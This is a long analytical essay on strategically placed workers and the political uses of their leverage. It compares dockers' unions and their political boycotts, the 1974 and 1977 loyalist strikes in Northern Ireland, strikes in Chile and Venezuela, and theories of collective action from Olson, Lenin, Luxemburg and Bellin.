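On 1 October 2024 about 45,000 ILA members stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas. Lee Fang, a journalist, reports that the union had first demanded a 77 per cent pay rise over six years and had turned down 50 per cent, although its members already earned more than $100,000 a year. It also wanted tighter limits on automated cranes and other labour-saving machines. Its president, Harold Daggett, had warned "I will cripple you" in a widely shared video.

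President Joe Biden declined to seek a court order against the strike. On the third day, employers increased their offer to a pay rise of about 62 per cent, which would take the top basic rate from $39 an hour to $63. The dockers went back to work while negotiators turned to automation. The two sides reached a deal on automation in January 2025, and union members approved the six-year contract the following month. The contract kept the existing ban on fully automated equipment. It allowed employers to introduce partly automated cranes, but they had to protect existing jobs and add workers alongside the new machines.

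Donald Trump had publicly sided with the union on automation in December. The World Socialist Web Site (2025), a Trotskyist outlet hostile to the leaders of both dock unions, says he brokered the contract.

The ILA's demands were about as narrow as those of the air traffic controllers in 1981, yet its members won a large pay rise after striking for three days. Their strike was legal, the employers had no obvious source of replacement crane operators, and a presidential election was five weeks away. The ILA's success is further evidence that narrow demands alone did not defeat the controllers.

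The ILA has also used its leverage for political causes, though usually different ones from the ILWU's. In January 1980 East Coast dockers boycotted Soviet cargo to protest the invasion of Afghanistan. The Christian Science Monitor's *West Coast dockers to move Soviet cargo* (1980) reported that the ILWU would keep handling Soviet cargo, but gave no reason. By the standard applied to Local 10, the East Coast boycott was also for a broad cause, because dockers stood to gain nothing from a Soviet withdrawal. The two unions therefore differ in their politics as well as in how willing they are to act for other people.

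### What leaders ask for in return

*In the Interest of Others*, by the political scientists Ahlquist and Levi (2013), offers the most developed explanation of such differences. It compares the ILWU and Australia's Waterside Workers' Federation (WWF), both of which often acted for political causes, with the ILA and the Teamsters, the American truck drivers' union. The University of Washington's *About the Book* says that the ILA and the Teamsters discouraged causes unrelated to their members' economic interests. This slightly overstates the case for the ILA, which boycotted communist countries.

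Ahlquist and Levi argue that when a union wins good contracts, its leaders can ask members for something in return, because the members are better off than they would be without the union. They call this a leadership rent. Suppose a union raises the pay of each of its 4,000 members by $20,000 a year, and the members will accept leaders who cost them $500 each. The leaders could spend the resulting $2 million on large salaries, or they could ask every member to give up a day's pay for a political stoppage. Either way, the members would still be much better off than without the union.

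In the theory, the founders' beliefs largely determine whether leaders seek money for themselves or support for political causes. The Teamsters and the ILA paid leaders high salaries or tolerated corruption, while the founders of the ILWU and the WWF wanted support for left-wing causes. But members who give up pay for a cause need to trust that their leaders are not cheating them and that enough other members will join in. The union's rules help with both. A call for sacrifice is more believable if officers earn about as much as dockers and members can easily remove them, and a vote shows each member how many others agree.

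*Union Democracy Reexamined* (Levi, Olson and colleagues, 2008) describes how the ILWU's rules make its officers accountable to members. The 1937 constitution ties the top officers' pay to members' pay, and 15 per cent of members can force a vote on removing an officer. Members elect the top officers directly and vote by secret ballot on contracts and strikes. Officers who lose an election usually go back to the docks, as the union's president did in 2000. By contrast, Fang reports that Daggett received more than $1 million in 2023 from the ILA and one of its New Jersey branches, about ten times what he says a well-paid member earned.

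Ahlquist and Levi argue that members come, over time, to see their interests as tied to those of other people, even in other countries. They call this a widening community of fate. ILWU members boycotted Salvadoran coffee from 1989 to 1991 after death squads killed Jesuit priests in El Salvador. WWF members boycotted Dutch ships in the 1940s to support Indonesian independence.

But the members' support was conditional. They refused to oppose the Korean War when Bridges asked them to. In August 1950 their delegates voted 63 to 9 to leave the left-wing World Federation of Trade Unions, although he strongly supported it. These defeats are good evidence that members were not simply obeying him, though he faced an opponent in only two of his 19 presidential elections.

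Four unions are too few to isolate the effect of pay or voting rules. Their bargaining positions also weren't identical, and *Labor at the Ports* (Monaco and Olsson 2005) finds marked differences in wages and work rules between the West, East and Gulf Coasts. Radical founders didn't appear by chance either. The West Coast dockers who followed Bridges had just been through a violent strike, and they may have chosen a radical leader because they already shared his views.

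### Leaders or members?

Cole (2014) argues in a review that the book gives the leaders too much credit. He finds that ordinary members drove the ILWU's campaign against apartheid from the start and had to push their elected officers to act. During the 1984 boycott, the union's representative on a joint committee privately agreed with the employers that the boycott broke the contract, and the union's monthly paper printed almost nothing about it. Cole adds that the union took few such actions over foreign causes during most of Bridges' presidency (1937–1977), though he accepts that the persecution of communists and the arrival of shipping containers partly explain this.

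Ahlquist and Levi could answer that the founders created a union in which about 20 activists could win a vote and use the hiring hall to carry it out. That defence is reasonable, but it changes the theory, because the rules then only make broad causes possible. Differences within the ILWU also suggest that the rules aren't enough. All its West Coast dockers worked under the same constitution and contract, yet Cole describes Local 10 as far ahead of the rest of the union on race, and says the Los Angeles and Portland branches had troubling records. By the late 1960s black workers were a majority of Local 10's roughly 4,000 members, and of no other branch. Local 10's membership and its committed activists better explain why the boycott of South African cargo began in San Francisco, since the union-wide rules can't explain a difference between branches.

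Political strikes might also be a disguised form of bargaining, since a short stoppage could remind employers how well members stick together. On 1 May 2008 the ILWU closed every West Coast port for a shift to protest against the war in Iraq, and contract talks began the next month. Ahlquist and Levi find that the union's political strikes had little to do with its bargaining calendar before the long dock strike of 1971–72, but were closely related to it afterwards. However, the stoppages don't seem to have shortened negotiations or prevented disputes. Cole traces the 2008 action to activists in Local 10, who had to persuade the large Los Angeles–Long Beach branch to take part. Some officials may have welcomed the show of strength, but the union's negotiators don't seem to have planned the action.

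### Do members learn these views or bring them?

If unions widen their members' concerns, members should hold different views from similar people who never joined. Ahlquist, Clayton and Levi tested this in *Provoking Preferences* (2014) by studying opinions on trade. West Coast dockers gain from imports because more containers mean more work, so standard trade theory predicts that they will favour free trade. But their union, the ILWU, has long opposed it, largely out of concern for other workers whose jobs might move abroad.

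The survey covered people who worked through the ILWU, including full members and casual workers not yet admitted to the union. Interviewers found a comparison group from the general public by dialling random telephone numbers. The researchers matched the two groups on personal characteristics to avoid comparing, for example, middle-aged dockers with students. They asked whether the government should place new limits on imports and how much confidence people had in the North American Free Trade Agreement. In the book's version of the study, Ahlquist and Levi also report on voting, political donations and attendance at demonstrations.

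ILWU members were more sceptical of trade than similar people outside the union, which does not fit their economic interests. The researchers conclude that belonging to the union changed the opinions members expressed.

Matching cannot rule out that people with these opinions were more likely to join. Someone from a family of left-wing dockers might resemble a neighbour in age, schooling and income but have grown up hearing about strikes. The researchers therefore also compared full members with casuals, and long-standing members with newer ones of the same age. These comparisons are more convincing because everyone in them had chosen dock work. But those who disliked the union's politics may have left before becoming full members, and some people may have given the interviewer the union's views instead of their own.

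Kim and Margalit (2017), in *Informed Preferences?*, address the problem more directly with a survey of American workers in many industries. They used the fact that workers in some states can refuse to join their workplace union, and examined what happened when a union changed its position on a trade agreement. If members had chosen a union because it shared their opinions, its change of position should have had little effect on them. They attribute at most a quarter of the difference between members and non-members to people choosing unions that already suited them. This suggests that unions change their members' minds, at least about trade.

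Opinions on trade are less clear evidence of a wide community of fate. The World Socialist Web Site reports that both the ILA and the ILWU backed protectionist measures in 2025. The ILA rarely strikes for outsiders, so concern for other workers may not be the only reason for backing such measures. Telling an interviewer that imports should be limited also carries no risk, whereas the dockers at Pier 80 risked fines and their jobs.

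### How the ILWU protected its own

The ILWU has also made deals that served its established members at the expense of other dockers. In 1960 Bridges accepted that machines were coming and signed a mechanisation and modernisation agreement, which let employers change how dockers worked and use fewer of them. In return, employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years, mainly to guarantee the earnings of fully registered dockers and to help older ones retire early. The union renewed the agreement in 1966. According to Levi and colleagues, employers got higher productivity and lower labour costs.

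The main losers were people who would otherwise have found work on the docks later, and they had no say. The guarantee also did not cover less senior dockers, known as the B-list. By the definition used so far, this was a sectional demand, like the ILA's limits on automation in 2025. The two unions made different bargains over machines, but both put the security of their existing members first.

Many ILWU members grew unhappy with mechanisation too. In 1971 they rejected the employers' next plan and struck for 134 days against Bridges' advice, but failed to win the terms they wanted.

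The ILWU's democracy has also been less open than its constitution suggests. Newcomers start as casuals, move up to the B-list and finally become full members, who get first choice of jobs. B-list workers can vote on contracts but not for officers, and casuals cannot vote at all. When the union closed ports to protest against a war in Iraq, its community of fate evidently included distant strangers, yet it denied a vote to people who worked beside its members.

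### Ports where position was not enough

American dockers could argue over how to use their leverage because they had strong unions. *No Magic Bullet* (Fox-Hodess, 2023) describes how Colombia's once-powerful national dockers' union collapsed when the government privatised the ports in the early 1990s. Three decades later, dockers there were still struggling for basic recognition, in what Fox-Hodess calls the most dangerous country in the world for trade unionists.

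She argues that strategic workers especially need allies. Their strikes disrupt many businesses and inconvenience the public, so governments often intervene, and governments can use force more easily against unpopular strikers. In Portugal, dockers fought a plan, required by the country's bailout after the debt crisis, to open their union-controlled labour pools to competition. They staged selective strikes, and Spanish dockers threatened to boycott ships from Lisbon. The Portuguese dockers also formed a coalition with groups such as the unemployed, who helped present the dispute as important to all Portuguese workers. The dockers won that stage of the dispute, though it is hard to separate the effect of the coalition from that of the threatened boycott.

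In Chile, students helped dockers answer hostile press coverage after police beat and arrested pickets, and the dockers later held solidarity strikes for the students. Strategic workers therefore have a practical reason to support broad causes, because they may need the same people's help in their next pay dispute. Dockers can sometimes manage without a broad coalition, as the ILA did when it won quickly in 2024, at least where the law protects their strike and the president does not intervene.

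Durban shows what can happen when neither condition holds. In 1969 about 2,000 black dockers struck for higher wages. Police beat them, the authorities deported strikers to rural areas, and employers replaced them. In October 1972 the dockers struck again, still without a legal union. They shouted their demands as a crowd instead of electing delegates whom the employers could dismiss, and won a modest pay rise. Although the dockers had asked for better pay for themselves, Cole argues that their example helped start the strikes of early 1973, in which tens of thousands of black workers across the city stopped work.

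In 1935, police quickly broke up a picket of Durban dockers who would not load meat for Italian troops in Ethiopia. By 2008 Durban's dockers had a legal union, and that April its members refused to unload a Chinese ship carrying three million rounds of ammunition and 1,500 rocket-propelled grenades for Robert Mugabe's government in Zimbabwe. Dockers in several other southern African ports refused too, and the ship took its cargo back to China. Their support made a great difference, because a ship that one port turns away can often unload at the next.

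European dockers tried the same tactic during the war in Gaza. In June 2025 dockers at Fos-sur-Mer, near Marseille, refused to load a container of machine-gun parts bound for Israel, and the ship sailed without it. The following month dockers at Piraeus, in Greece, refused to handle a shipment of steel that they believed was for Israeli arms production. These refusals stopped particular shipments, but exporters could try other routes. The dockers also had to know what was in the containers. The French dockers acted after journalists revealed the shipment, and Local 10 had relied on a clerk to identify the South African cargo.

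## Is a broad cause always the public's cause?

In May 1974 power-station workers in Northern Ireland cut the region's electricity to bring down its government, which fell within two weeks. They asked for nothing for themselves. Their demand was broad because it concerned who should govern everyone in the region, but a large part of the public opposed it. Strikers against elected presidents in Chile in 1972–73 and Venezuela in 2002–03 also claimed to act for the nation. In both countries, owners or managers as well as employees stopped work.

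### Power-sharing in Northern Ireland

Unionists, who were mostly Protestant and wanted Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, had governed it alone for half a century. In March 1972, during the worst years of violence, the British government abolished their parliament at Stormont. A year later it proposed an Assembly of 78 members and an executive that unionists would share with nationalists, who wanted a united Ireland. It also proposed a Council of Ireland to handle matters of interest to both north and south.

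Voters seemed willing to try this. A poll of 950 people, published that May in the magazine Fortnight (1973), found "almost total support" for making the proposals work. Melaugh, in *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*, counts 52 of the Assembly members elected in June 1973 as at least notionally in favour and 26 as against. The Executive took office on 1 January 1974 under Brian Faulkner, a unionist. Its voting members were six unionists, four nationalists and one from the cross-community Alliance Party.

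Many unionists feared the Council of Ireland, which politicians had agreed in outline at Sunningdale, in England, in December 1973. The Irish News recalls that the nationalist politician Hugh Logue made this fear worse by calling the council "the vehicle that would trundle Unionists into a united Ireland". In the British general election of February 1974, a coalition of unionists opposed to Sunningdale won 11 of Northern Ireland's 12 seats and said the people had rejected power-sharing. That week, The Irish News' *Loyalist Victory Will Be Hollow One* (1974) objected that there had also been a massive vote in favour. The coalition had won about 51 per cent of the vote, a far smaller majority than its share of the seats implied.

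### How the power workers did it

The Ulster Workers' Council (UWC) demanded new elections to the Assembly. *Fourteen May Days* (Anderson, 1994) describes the UWC as a very small, informal committee. About a dozen people came to its meeting on the Saturday before the strike. Its main figures were Harry Murray, a shop steward at the Harland and Wolff shipyard in Belfast, and Billy Kelly, a power worker. The UWC had more faith in electricity as a political weapon because British miners had just cut power supplies enough to put industry on a three-day week and bring about an election.

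On 14 May, Ernest Baird, a politician in the anti-Sunningdale coalition, told the Assembly that the power workers would cut Northern Ireland's electricity from about 725 megawatts to about 400. Homes, farms, hospitals and drainage used about two-thirds of the normal supply, or some 480 megawatts, so even shutting every factory would not have left enough for them. The minister of commerce, the nationalist John Hume, would have to choose who went without, and Baird said in advance that any hardship would be Hume's fault. The argument was absurd, but Anderson finds that by the end a large proportion of Protestants did blame the Executive for the damage.

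That evening the Assembly voted 44 to 28 against the opponents of Sunningdale, and Murray announced the strike. By lunchtime the next day electricity supply was down to 60 per cent of normal, and by 20 May it was down to about a third. The strikers shut both of Belfast's power stations, while Ballylumford, near Larne, kept running at a reduced level. A few years later Ballylumford had 450 workers and generated two-thirds of the region's electricity. The Executive learned that the army could not run the stations on its own, so the government had no substitute workforce like the supervisors who replaced striking American air traffic controllers in 1981.

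### Strike or lock-out?

On the first morning, most people in Northern Ireland went to work. At the shipyard, support came mainly from a couple of hundred scaffolders. Few people attended their first meeting, so they went round the yard and gathered a larger crowd at lunchtime. The scaffolders asked the men whether they opposed Sunningdale, which most did, and then told them they were on strike. The Irish News reports that 3,000 men voted for the strike and the entire workforce left. Anderson adds that rumours were spreading about barricades and burning cars, and that some men were still working in mid-afternoon.

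Loyalist paramilitaries, armed groups of hardline unionists, also did much to stop people working. The largest, the Ulster Defence Association (UDA), had about 6,000 members. Its commander, Andy Tyrie, thought the UWC had badly overestimated its support. At a meeting in the UDA's headquarters early in May, the paramilitaries made the UWC commit to a date. In Larne, men in combat jackets carried clubs and made sure shops closed. At a Belfast engineering works, a UWC member in sunglasses walked between the machines shaking his fist, and many of the workers left soon afterwards. Anderson argues that people who went home because they had no electricity or were frightened were locked out, not on strike.

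The stoppage also spread for reasons other than intimidation. Melaugh gives most weight to the alienation that had grown among Protestants over the previous five years, which led many to support the strike at least tacitly. He also cites the British government's "shambolic" response and the backing of workers in power, gas and petrol supply. The shipyard's chief shop steward opposed the strike at first but later changed his mind.

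It is hard to tell how much of this support was genuine. On 21 May only about 200 people followed Len Murray, the head of Britain's Trades Union Congress, on a march back to work. The small turnout suggests support for the strike, but a hostile crowd attacked some marchers despite a police and army escort, so many others may have stayed away out of fear.

### The fall of the Executive

The UWC soon took on some of the work of a government. It decided which services were essential, issued permits and controlled much of the petrol. The Iranian oil workers of 1978 also kept some fuel flowing to the public, but the UWC and its allies also decided who could pass a roadblock and when shops could open, and armed groups enforced their decisions.

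On 22 May the Executive agreed to postpone parts of the Sunningdale agreement until 1977 and to shrink the Council of Ireland. The strike leaders rejected this. If the Council had been their only objection, they would have had good reason to bargain. Three days later the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, referred to "spongers" in a television broadcast. Many Protestants thought he meant all of them, and some wore small sponges on their lapels to support the strike.

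The army took over 21 petrol stations on 27 May. According to Workers' Liberty's *When Protestant workers smashed power-sharing* (2014), the army moved less oil in the first few hours than the UWC had been moving. The UWC withdrew its help with essential services, including bread and milk, and announced that Ballylumford would close at midnight. Faulkner wanted Merlyn Rees, the British minister for Northern Ireland, to meet the strikers, but Rees refused. On 28 May Faulkner and his unionist colleagues resigned. The strikers began returning to work the next day, and Britain governed the region directly.

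The strikers brought down the Executive, but they never got the majority-rule government many of them wanted. In 1975 voters elected a convention to propose a new constitution, and the anti-Sunningdale coalition won most of the seats. The convention recommended a return to majority rule, which nationalists condemned and the British government rejected. The election supports the strikers' claim that most voters no longer wanted the arrangements of 1974. But it does not show that those voters approved of the strike, and an overwhelmingly Protestant majority had little claim to speak for Catholics.

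### When Ballylumford voted no

In May 1977 Ian Paisley, a Protestant preacher and politician, led a second strike. He and his allies wanted a majority-rule parliament and tougher action against the Irish Republican Army (IRA). *Paisley* (Moloney and Pollak, 1986) reports that Kelly promised the support of the workers at the Ballylumford power station but had barely consulted them. A delegation of the workers met the new British minister, Roy Mason, who signed a statement promising a larger and better-armed police force, among other measures. The workers then voted nearly three to two against striking.

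When Paisley went to plead with the power workers, they told him he could have a full electricity supply or none. A total blackout would have killed people in hospitals and old people's homes, so he backed down. The UDA had again sent gangs to close factories, and the police had logged 1,000 complaints of intimidation by the third day, but the strike collapsed after ten days. Intimidation evidently could not make up for the lack of the power workers' support. The comparison is imperfect, though, because in 1977 the police also removed more than 700 roadblocks, and the largest unionist party opposed the strike.

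Within a week of the defeat, Paisley's party more than doubled its number of local councillors. Many people who had ignored his strike must have voted for him. The second strike therefore shows, more clearly than the first, that people can support a cause and still not want strikers to impose it.

### Truck owners and miners in Chile

Salvador Allende, a socialist, became president of Chile in 1970 with about 36 per cent of the vote. His government nationalised the large copper mines and took over many other companies. In October 1972 truck owners stopped work after the government planned a state trucking company in the far south. Their demand was sectional at first, because they were defending their own businesses. Bus and taxi drivers, shopkeepers, doctors, nurses, airline pilots, engineers and some peasants soon joined them, and the opposition parties supported the stoppage.

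The article collection *Chile* estimates that the stoppage cost $150 million to $200 million in lost production. It came during planting and contributed to a 25 per cent fall in the 1973 harvest. Factories suffered less, because workers tried to keep them running against their managers' wishes. People on both sides could therefore claim to speak for ordinary Chileans. The dispute ended in November, after Allende brought military commanders into his cabinet.

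The truck owners also had some foreign help. The US Senate Select Committee's *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975) found that the American body overseeing covert operations had not approved support for the strikers. But the United States funded private groups that backed them, and one of these groups passed on a small amount of CIA money. The United States still did not create the stoppage, since so many Chileans joined it.

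The copper miners had more leverage. Copper earned 83 per cent of Chile's foreign exchange, according to a 1971 speech by Allende in Dissent's *Chile*. In April 1973 workers at El Teniente, the world's largest underground copper mine, struck over how to calculate a pay increase. The mine produced three-tenths of Chile's copper exports, so it would have earned about a quarter of the country's foreign exchange. By mid-June the strike had cost over $40 million and forced Chile to suspend copper exports, according to The Press' *Uneasy peace in Chile* (1973).

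Allende said the dispute had begun over pay but become political. Whitaker and Vergara (2021), in *‘To work more, produce more and defend the revolution’*, largely agree, saying that most of the strikers were white-collar staff and that one union leader, Guillermo Medina, later gained privileges under the dictatorship. The World Socialist Web Site (2015) instead describes more than 10,000 miners striking over falling real wages, and says the government denounced them as "agents of fascism".

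One leader's career is weak evidence of what thousands of strikers wanted. Workers at the same mine had already struck over pay for eight weeks in the 1960s, under an earlier government, according to a report carried by the Alicia Patterson Foundation. The opposition used the 1973 dispute, with a march to the capital and photographs of strikers fighting Allende's supporters. But the workers' demand was still sectional, even though it helped people who wanted to bring down the government.

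In the congressional elections of March 1973, the opposition won about 55 per cent of the vote and Allende's coalition about 44, but the opposition did not win the two-thirds of the Senate it needed to remove him. In September the armed forces overthrew him. The dictatorship that followed killed more than 3,000 people. Whitaker and Vergara calculate that by 1979 workers in the large copper mines were earning just over half of what they had earned in 1972.

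In April 1983, ten years after the El Teniente strike, the copper workers' confederation used its position very differently, calling a day of protest against the dictator, Augusto Pinochet. On 11 May tens of thousands of workers demanded a return to democracy and an end to his economic policies. In June miners stopped production at El Teniente for 24 hours. The authorities arrested the confederation's leaders, and several thousand miners lost their jobs.

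### The Venezuelan oil stoppage

Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, provided most of the country's export income. In February 2002 President Hugo Chávez dismissed the company's president and appointed a new board. Managers called the new directors inexperienced political appointees and went on strike in April. Chávez dismissed seven of the managers live on television. A coup removed him on 11 April, but he was back in office within two days.

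A second strike began on 2 December as part of a general strike organised by union and business leaders. They first pressed for a referendum on Chávez's rule, but by 12 December the oil strikers were refusing to return to work until he resigned, as the Los Angeles Times' *Venezuela Fires Strike Leaders* (2002) reported. Exports had stopped by then. Oil output fell from about 3 million barrels a day in November to well under 1 million in January.

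The two sides disagree about who was on strike. The Revolutionary Communist Group, which supported Chávez, says about 30,000 technicians and administrators stayed away while most production workers kept working. It also says the National Guard caught managers trying to weld refinery gates shut. Human Rights Watch's *Organized Labor* describes a strike by both workers and managers. PDVSA had roughly 40,000 employees, so 30,000 may be too high or may include contractors.

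Chávez called the stoppage a coup attempt and dismissed more than 18,000 people, close to half the workforce. PDVSA also told its contractors not to hire them. The company put its losses at $9.05 billion, according to a critical article in Diario La Región (2013), while Human Rights Watch cites an estimate of $20 billion for the whole oil industry. Like Ronald Reagan in 1981, Chávez won because he could keep some of the industry running and was willing to accept the losses.

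A committee of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, condemned the dismissals. International law does not protect strikes with purely political aims, but the committee found that the oil strikers had also made demands about economic policy and how the government ran the company, so their strike was legitimate union activity. Oddly, this rule gives strikers with some economic claims of their own more protection than strikers who act only for a political cause.

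Chávez had won about 60 per cent of the vote in 2000. In August 2004 his opponents obtained a recall referendum, which the constitution allowed once he had served half his term, and about 59 per cent voted to keep him. The referendum is better evidence of public opinion than either side's crowds, but it doesn't establish what Venezuelans wanted during the strike, because by 2004 oil income had recovered and Chávez had started popular social programmes.

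### A fair way to decide, or an answer?

Some strikers demand a fair way of making decisions, such as free elections, legal unions or a free press, while others demand a particular decision, such as a president's resignation or the end of an agreement. The Gdańsk strikers of 1980 mainly wanted a fairer way of making decisions. Independent unions would let other workers press their own claims, including ones the shipyard workers might dislike. Strikers who demand a particular decision leave their opponents much less room to argue for something else.

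| Strikers | Main demands | Procedure or outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland, 1974 | New elections; an end to the Sunningdale arrangements | Both |
| Northern Ireland, 1977 | Majority rule; tougher security | A disputed procedure, and an outcome |
| Chilean truck owners, 1972 | Protection from a state competitor | Outcome |
| El Teniente, 1973 | Higher pay | Outcome, and sectional |
| Chilean copper workers, 1983 | A return to democracy; different economic policies | Both, but mainly procedure |
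| Venezuela, 2002–03 | A referendum, then the president's resignation | Procedure, then outcome |

The distinction works well for Gdańsk and the truck owners, and poorly for Northern Ireland. The UWC's demand for new elections was as procedural as any of Solidarity's, but its conduct makes it hard to claim that the strike was defending votes. Glen Barr, who chaired the strike's organising committee, wanted to begin after the Assembly vote because the opponents of Sunningdale were bound to lose and the defeat could set off the strike. The UWC then closed workplaces by force, so many people had no free choice about joining.

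It also matters whether people already have a lawful way to change their government. Poles in 1980 and Chileans in 1983 had none. Allende's opponents had an election five months away when the truck owners stopped work, and Chávez's opponents could seek a recall vote from August 2003. But a government that faces elections can still act unfairly. Venezuela's Supreme Court suspended a referendum due in February 2003, and Human Rights Watch found that the government interfered in union elections and refused to bargain with established unions.

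A serious objection to the distinction is that strikers on every side, and the governments they oppose, say they are defending democracy. Unionists cited their majority in February 1974, while the Executive cited the Assembly that voters had elected eight months earlier. Chávez's government defended its control of union elections as a way to make unions democratic. Looking at what strikers do, and not only what they demand, can show that some of these claims are false, but it can't settle which procedure is fair. Majority rule in Northern Ireland meant permanent government by one community, which power-sharing was meant to prevent, and a strike is a poor way to choose between the two.

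Procedural demands don't guarantee a democratic result, since a clerical state followed the Iranian strikes. Demanding an outcome isn't always wrong, either. The San Francisco dockers who refused South African cargo in 1984 wanted to end apartheid in South Africa, where most people could not vote. They withheld their own labour from a few goods on one ship, while the UWC cut off a whole region's electricity and used armed men to keep others from working.

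## When do strategic workers press broad demands?

The power workers at Ballylumford helped to bring down a government in 1974 but voted against trying it again in 1977. They ran the same power station both times, so their position in production alone cannot explain why they acted differently. Writers disagree about whether such choices depend most on the size of the group, the influence of political activists, the experience of striking, or how much the workers have to lose.

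### Olson's arithmetic

The economist Mancur Olson gave the most pessimistic account in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). Suppose a group earns a share *s* of society's income and bears the same share of any general loss. If it makes a demand that brings it a gain *G* and costs society as a whole *L*, it comes out ahead whenever *G* is greater than *sL*. A group with 1 per cent of income therefore benefits as long as society loses less than 100 times what the group gains. If the group gains €10 million and society loses €990 million, the group's share of the loss is €9.9 million, which leaves it €100,000 better off.

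By the same calculation, a small group has little financial incentive to pursue a public cause. If it bears the whole cost *C* of winning something worth *B* to society, it gets back only its share, *sB*. A group with a 1 per cent share that gives up €10 million in wages gains financially only if the cause is worth more than €1 billion to society.

By the same calculation, encompassing organisations should have less reason to press demands that harm society, because their share *s* is large. Poland in 1980–81 shows how much size matters, if numbers of workers can stand in for income. The Lenin Shipyard's 18,000 workers were 0.15 per cent of the country's 12 million wage earners, so they could gain from a demand even if society lost more than 600 times as much. Solidarity's membership later equalled roughly 80 per cent of the number of wage earners. At that size, a demand would stop benefiting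 members once society lost about 1.25 times what they gained.

Yet the order of events in Poland fits Olson's argument poorly. The strikers demanded independent unions for everyone when at most 6 per cent of wage earners were on strike, before the encompassing organisation existed. The few hundred people who stayed in the yard on 16 August turned down a private gain, even though they were a tiny group.

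Olson could reply that independent unions were also valuable to the shipyard workers themselves. A government that controls wages, prices and the police can grant a pay rise one month and take it back the next, as the young man on the scaffold in Abadan warned, so workers who want to keep the rise need something that stops the government from reversing it. This is a good reply, and it makes Olson's theory more specific. The theory now predicts that small groups will press broad demands when they can't secure their own gains without them, and only sectional demands when a court will enforce their contract.

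The arithmetic also leaves out the fact that losses aren't always spread in proportion to income. Strikers who cut off the electricity, for example, lose power along with everyone else. It also leaves out the difficulty of getting a group to act together. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson had pointed out that each member can enjoy what the others win without helping to win it. He thought large groups therefore needed rewards or penalties aimed at individuals. Unions have used strike pay and closed shops for this, and strikers have used insults, stone-throwing and more serious violence. This problem is just as serious for a pay strike as for a political one, so it can't explain why a group that has managed to strike makes one demand rather than another. Ahlquist and Levi's theory addresses that choice, starting with leaders who ask members for support in return for a good contract.

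### Lenin and Luxemburg on pay strikes

Russian revolutionaries had argued about the same problem eighty years earlier. In *What Is to Be Done?* (1902), Vladimir Lenin claimed that workers left to themselves would learn to form unions, fight their employers and demand labour laws from the government, but would not arrive at socialism. He thought socialist ideas had to come from outside their conflict with employers, and he wanted a disciplined party of revolutionaries to bring them. If he was right, a pay strike will usually end when the employer meets the pay demand, unless organised activists with wider aims have a following among the strikers.

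Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-born socialist active in Germany, drew a different lesson from the Russian Revolution of 1905. In *The Mass Strike* (1906) she described how the dismissal of a few workers at the Putilov engineering works led to a general strike in St Petersburg. After troops shot workers marching to the Tsar's palace that January, political strikes spread across the empire. These broke up into many local disputes about wages and hours. The disputes drew in people who had never struck before and prepared them for the next political strike. She concluded that no party could start such a movement by ordering it, and that workers learned their politics mainly by striking.

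Her account predicts that demands will broaden during a strike, as strikers encounter the police and other strikers. It also predicts that demands will shift from politics back to pay, which people who see pay strikes as a lower stage tend to forget. Lenin later moved closer to her view, saying in a January 1917 lecture that the combination of economic and political strikes had given the 1905 movement its strength.

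The earlier cases partly support each of them. Abadan's militants were calling for an end to martial law three weeks before most strikers agreed with them, so activists alone were not enough. The strikers came to agree after the army's behaviour changed, as Luxemburg would expect. Gdańsk fits her account less well, because most of July's pay strikes ended with a settlement, and the strike that continued was at the yard where activists had prepared for years.

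The two accounts are hard to separate because activists and angry workers usually appear together. A better test would be a large strike that started without any party's involvement, in a country where political organisation outside the ruling party had barely begun. The Soviet coal strike of 1989 comes close to meeting these conditions.

### Bellin on workers with privileges to protect

In *Contingent Democrats* (2000), the political scientist Eva Bellin asks why organised labour fought for democracy in some developing countries and avoided the subject in others. She looks at state dependence, meaning how far unions rely on the state for money, legal protection and influence. She also looks at what she calls aristocratic position, meaning how much better off organised workers are than the rest of the population in pay, job security and benefits. She argues that workers with much to lose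 on both counts will support the government that looks after them, even a dictatorship.

| | Unions depend heavily on the state | Unions depend little on the state |
|---|---|---|
| Members much better off than most people | Against democracy: Mexico, Tunisia | Leaning towards democracy: no case |
| Members not much better off | Ambivalent: Egypt | For democracy: South Korea, Zambia |

Mexico's main union confederation, the CTM, received subsidies and closed shops from the ruling party, and its members had favoured access to housing and credit. In 1977 it denounced the legalisation of left-wing parties, and in 1988 it protested when the opposition did well in the elections. South Korean unions got only repression from the state. In the 1970s just one in ten workers in manufacturing and mining earned enough to meet the government's own minimum living standard, and organised labour joined students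 and church activists in demanding reform.

Zambia is the closest example to the workers compared here, because copper miners formed the core of its union movement and copper supplied most of its foreign exchange. When copper prices collapsed in the 1980s, low- and middle-income workers lost an average of 55 per cent of their wages. The government responded with repression, and the unions used their strikes, committees and leaders to support the campaign for multi-party elections. Similarly, Chile's copper workers turned against the dictatorship after it had cut their earnings.

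Bellin describes how Egyptian union leaders' position on democracy changed. In the 1970s, they condemned plans for a multi-party system. Two decades later, when the government set out to weaken job security and privatise state firms, some union leaders began to speak in favour of democracy, although they stopped short of founding a labour party.

Bellin's table includes no country where workers are well paid without help from the state. Workers who can stop an economy may belong in this empty cell, because employers fear them enough to pay them well. Bellin expects such workers to lean towards democracy, since nobody can punish them by withdrawing favours. The Iranian oil workers don't quite fit the cell, because the state owned their employer and the secret police ran their unions. They are evidence against her argument, because they earned more than most Iranians, and the Ahwaz office staff,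 who had better terms than the production workers, were among the first to make political demands.

Bellin acknowledges that her evidence is weak, because she examines ten cases with four explanatory factors across workers and business owners, and chose her main cases because their outcomes differed. An anonymous reader suggested to her that democracy inside the unions might be the better predictor. She doubts this, because some democratic unions with little bargaining power also made deals with dictators, but says it needs more research. Later events in Tunisia are harder for her theory to explain. The country's union federation supported President Ben Ali in the 1990s, but its local branches joined the uprising that overthrew him in January 2011. In 2015 a group of four organisations that included the federation won the Nobel Peace Prize for helping to negotiate a democratic transition.

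### The miners' strikes of 1989–91

On 10 July 1989, miners coming off shift in Mezhdurechensk, in western Siberia's Kuzbass coalfield, refused to go home. They wanted better food supplies, extra pay for evening and night work, and soap. Within two weeks the strike had reached the other main coalfields, including the Donbas in Ukraine and Vorkuta in the Arctic. The usual figure is 400,000 strikers, but *State Society Protest*, a study of the Donbas miners, gives more than 500,000.

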